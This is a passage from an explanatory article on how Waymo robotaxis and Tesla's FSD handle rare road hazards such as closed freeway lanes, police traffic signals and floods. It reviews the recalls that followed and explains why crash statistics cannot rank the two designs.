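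If the driver's account is right, the software didn't respond to the closure and the driver-monitoring system didn't get him to take over. An older federal investigation dealt mainly with driver monitoring. It began in 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance product. The resulting recall of about two million cars made alerts more prominent and let Tesla suspend inattentive drivers' use of a feature. These changes may keep more drivers attentive, but they don't improve the car's ability to interpret hazards such as a row of flares. In April 2024, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed.

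Public records often omit the details needed to diagnose such crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on three deaths for which the federal records are redacted. Autopilot and FSD are different products, so a crash in which either may have been active is poor evidence about end-to-end driving.

### Waymos in closed lanes

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Phoenix area, Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car sped up in a construction zone in May, despite the signs and lights.

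In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the fault may have occurred because its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else. That would resemble the school-bus fault, in which the software prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting.

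The validation layer, which is supposed to enforce traffic laws, didn't keep these cars out of the closed lanes. Waymo hasn't explained why. Such a layer can't enforce a closure that the perception system hasn't recognised, and it may approve a plan to enter a closed lane if its rules put avoiding a collision above obeying the closure.

Waymo stopped freeway trips in May. On 16 June, it began installing new software to detect construction zones and keep out of them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a repost of federal recall data. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway trips resumed in July.

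The problem recurred. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymos entered a construction zone on 5 November and that another tried to get past police cars the next day. The police were conducting a traffic break, which Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes as one or more patrol cars weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. There may be open road on either side of the patrol car, so a driver has to understand what the weaving means. Hogan worked it out the first time he saw it, partly because he assumed that a police car with its lights on had an official reason to weave.

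California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It also issued a recall that covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None caused a collision or injury.

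### An officer out of view

Waymo issued a second recall the same day, over a crash on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The crash resembles the earlier example of a ball that has rolled out of sight.

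AutoSpies concludes that the car failed to retain the instruction. That is plausible, but the car could also have retained it and wrongly treated it as no longer applicable. The first fault would require better memory, while the second would require a better way to determine when an instruction ends. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, but does not explain what the update changed.

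In August, between the crash and the update, Waymo used an officer's hand signals as its example of what a vision-language model helps a car interpret. In the May crash, the car apparently interpreted the signal correctly at first. It made its mistake later, when the officer was no longer in view.

### Floods, towed vehicles and other obstacles

After a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, the company's interim remedy, according to NHTSA, was to tighten weather limits and update its maps, with a full remedy still to come. These restrictions work even if the car judges water depth poorly, provided someone can predict where the water will be.

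Two errors by Waymo's cars show how difficult it is to set one limit for all flooded roads. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets even with the interim remedy in place. In early May, a Waymo in Austin made the opposite error and blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road, while drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The car may have been right to be cautious if it couldn't tell how deep the water was.

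Earlier Waymo recalls concerned more ordinary objects. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions one over wrong predictions of a towed vehicle's movement and another over poles. A towed vehicle can point one way while moving another, so a system that uses orientation to predict its path could easily be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) adds a recall of 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

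Incidents involving animals have affected Waymo's reputation more than they have influenced its recalls. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) attributes the company's decision to publish its architecture partly to incidents in which its cars killed pets.

### What the fixes were

| Problem | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | Weather limits and map updates | More cars entered flooded streets |
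| Waymo, construction zones | No freeway trips, then new software | Cars entered closed lanes again |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn 2026 | No freeway trips | New software still in development |
| Waymo, officer out of view | New software | Too early to judge |
| Tesla, red lights in Joppa | Unspecified action | Wider investigation apparently still open |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Updated warning system | Might have affected three of nine crashes |

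The clearest fixes are restrictions on where and when the cars may drive. A car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, however well or badly its software handles cones. But its trips are longer, and it will be no better at handling cones when it returns to freeways.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether new software contains a new rule or a network trained on new data. In the June filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo uses the phrase "improved awareness", which could mean either. The difference matters because the two would probably fail in different ways. A rule that recognises certain arrangements of cones may miss a new arrangement, while retraining may improve average performance without fixing the particular case.

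### Crash rates

Waymo's overall crash record is strong despite its recalls. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025 with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Waymo had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: crashes that set off an airbag, caused any injury, or caused serious injury or death. For crashes involving pedestrians, the Los Angeles Times reports Waymo's own estimate that it is 13 times safer than human drivers, or about 92% fewer such crashes.

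These are the company's figures, and Tsui's slide gives no confidence intervals. To illustrate the uncertainty with invented counts, suppose human drivers would have had 60 crashes of some kind over the same distance and Waymo had 5, a reduction of about 92%. If we treat the 60 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 81% to 97%. Even an 81% reduction would be very large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage. The choice of comparison group could matter more, because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding.

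Tesla's published comparisons are harder to use. In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called Tesla's claims for FSD misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. According to NHTSA, limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have led the company to underreport crashes in poor visibility for part of the period under investigation.

### Why these numbers can't rank the designs

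Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, whereas most of Tesla's record comes from cars with a human supervisor. Digital Trends describes a driver who reportedly swerved at the last moment when FSD didn't slow for a railway crossing in fog. If the driver prevents a crash, the software's error isn't counted, so the crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Supervision can also make driving less safe if the driver trusts the software too much and stops watching the road.

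The cars also face different conditions. Waymo chooses its cities and can keep its cars away from freeways or heavy rain, while Tesla owners can use FSD in many more places. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so their advantage in fog or glare may come from these sensors and have little to do with the validation layer.

Counting incidents per vehicle would be even more misleading. NHTSA's first 58 reports on Tesla's traffic violations come to about one per 50,000 vehicles, and Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents to about one per 400, which would make Waymo look more than 100 times worse. But Waymo can review the logs of every car it owns, while most of the Tesla reports came from owners who chose to complain. The two counts also cover different violations over different periods, and a robotaxi may drive all day while a private car is usually parked.

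Even a perfectly matched comparison might not reveal a large difference in how two systems handle a rare hazard. Suppose each system drives 170 million miles and has about 170 injury crashes unrelated to the hazard. Each also meets the hazard once every million miles, and the first has an injury crash in 2% of these encounters and the second in 10%. The totals would then be about 173 and 187, a gap of 14 crashes. Chance alone would give that gap a standard deviation of about 19, so nobody could reliably tell from the totals that the second system was five times as likely to have an injury crash when it met the hazard.

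Crash rates don't include errors that happen not to cause a crash. The 11 closed-lane incidents added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, although workers could have been in those lanes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports an analysis of federal data that found Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even as California declared its freeway driving an imminent hazard. Both can be true, because very few of those miles involve a closed lane.

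The road record therefore gives no good reason to prefer one design for rare hazards. Waymo's cars have a validation layer but still drove between cones and moved off before a hazard had ended, which suggests that adding such a layer is not enough. Tesla's red-light crashes suggest that training a network on an enormous amount of driving doesn't ensure that it learns when to stay stopped either. Showing whether the validation layer helps would require Waymo to publish how often the layer rejects dangerous plans and how often it rejects good ones, or to run the same planner in simulation with and without it.
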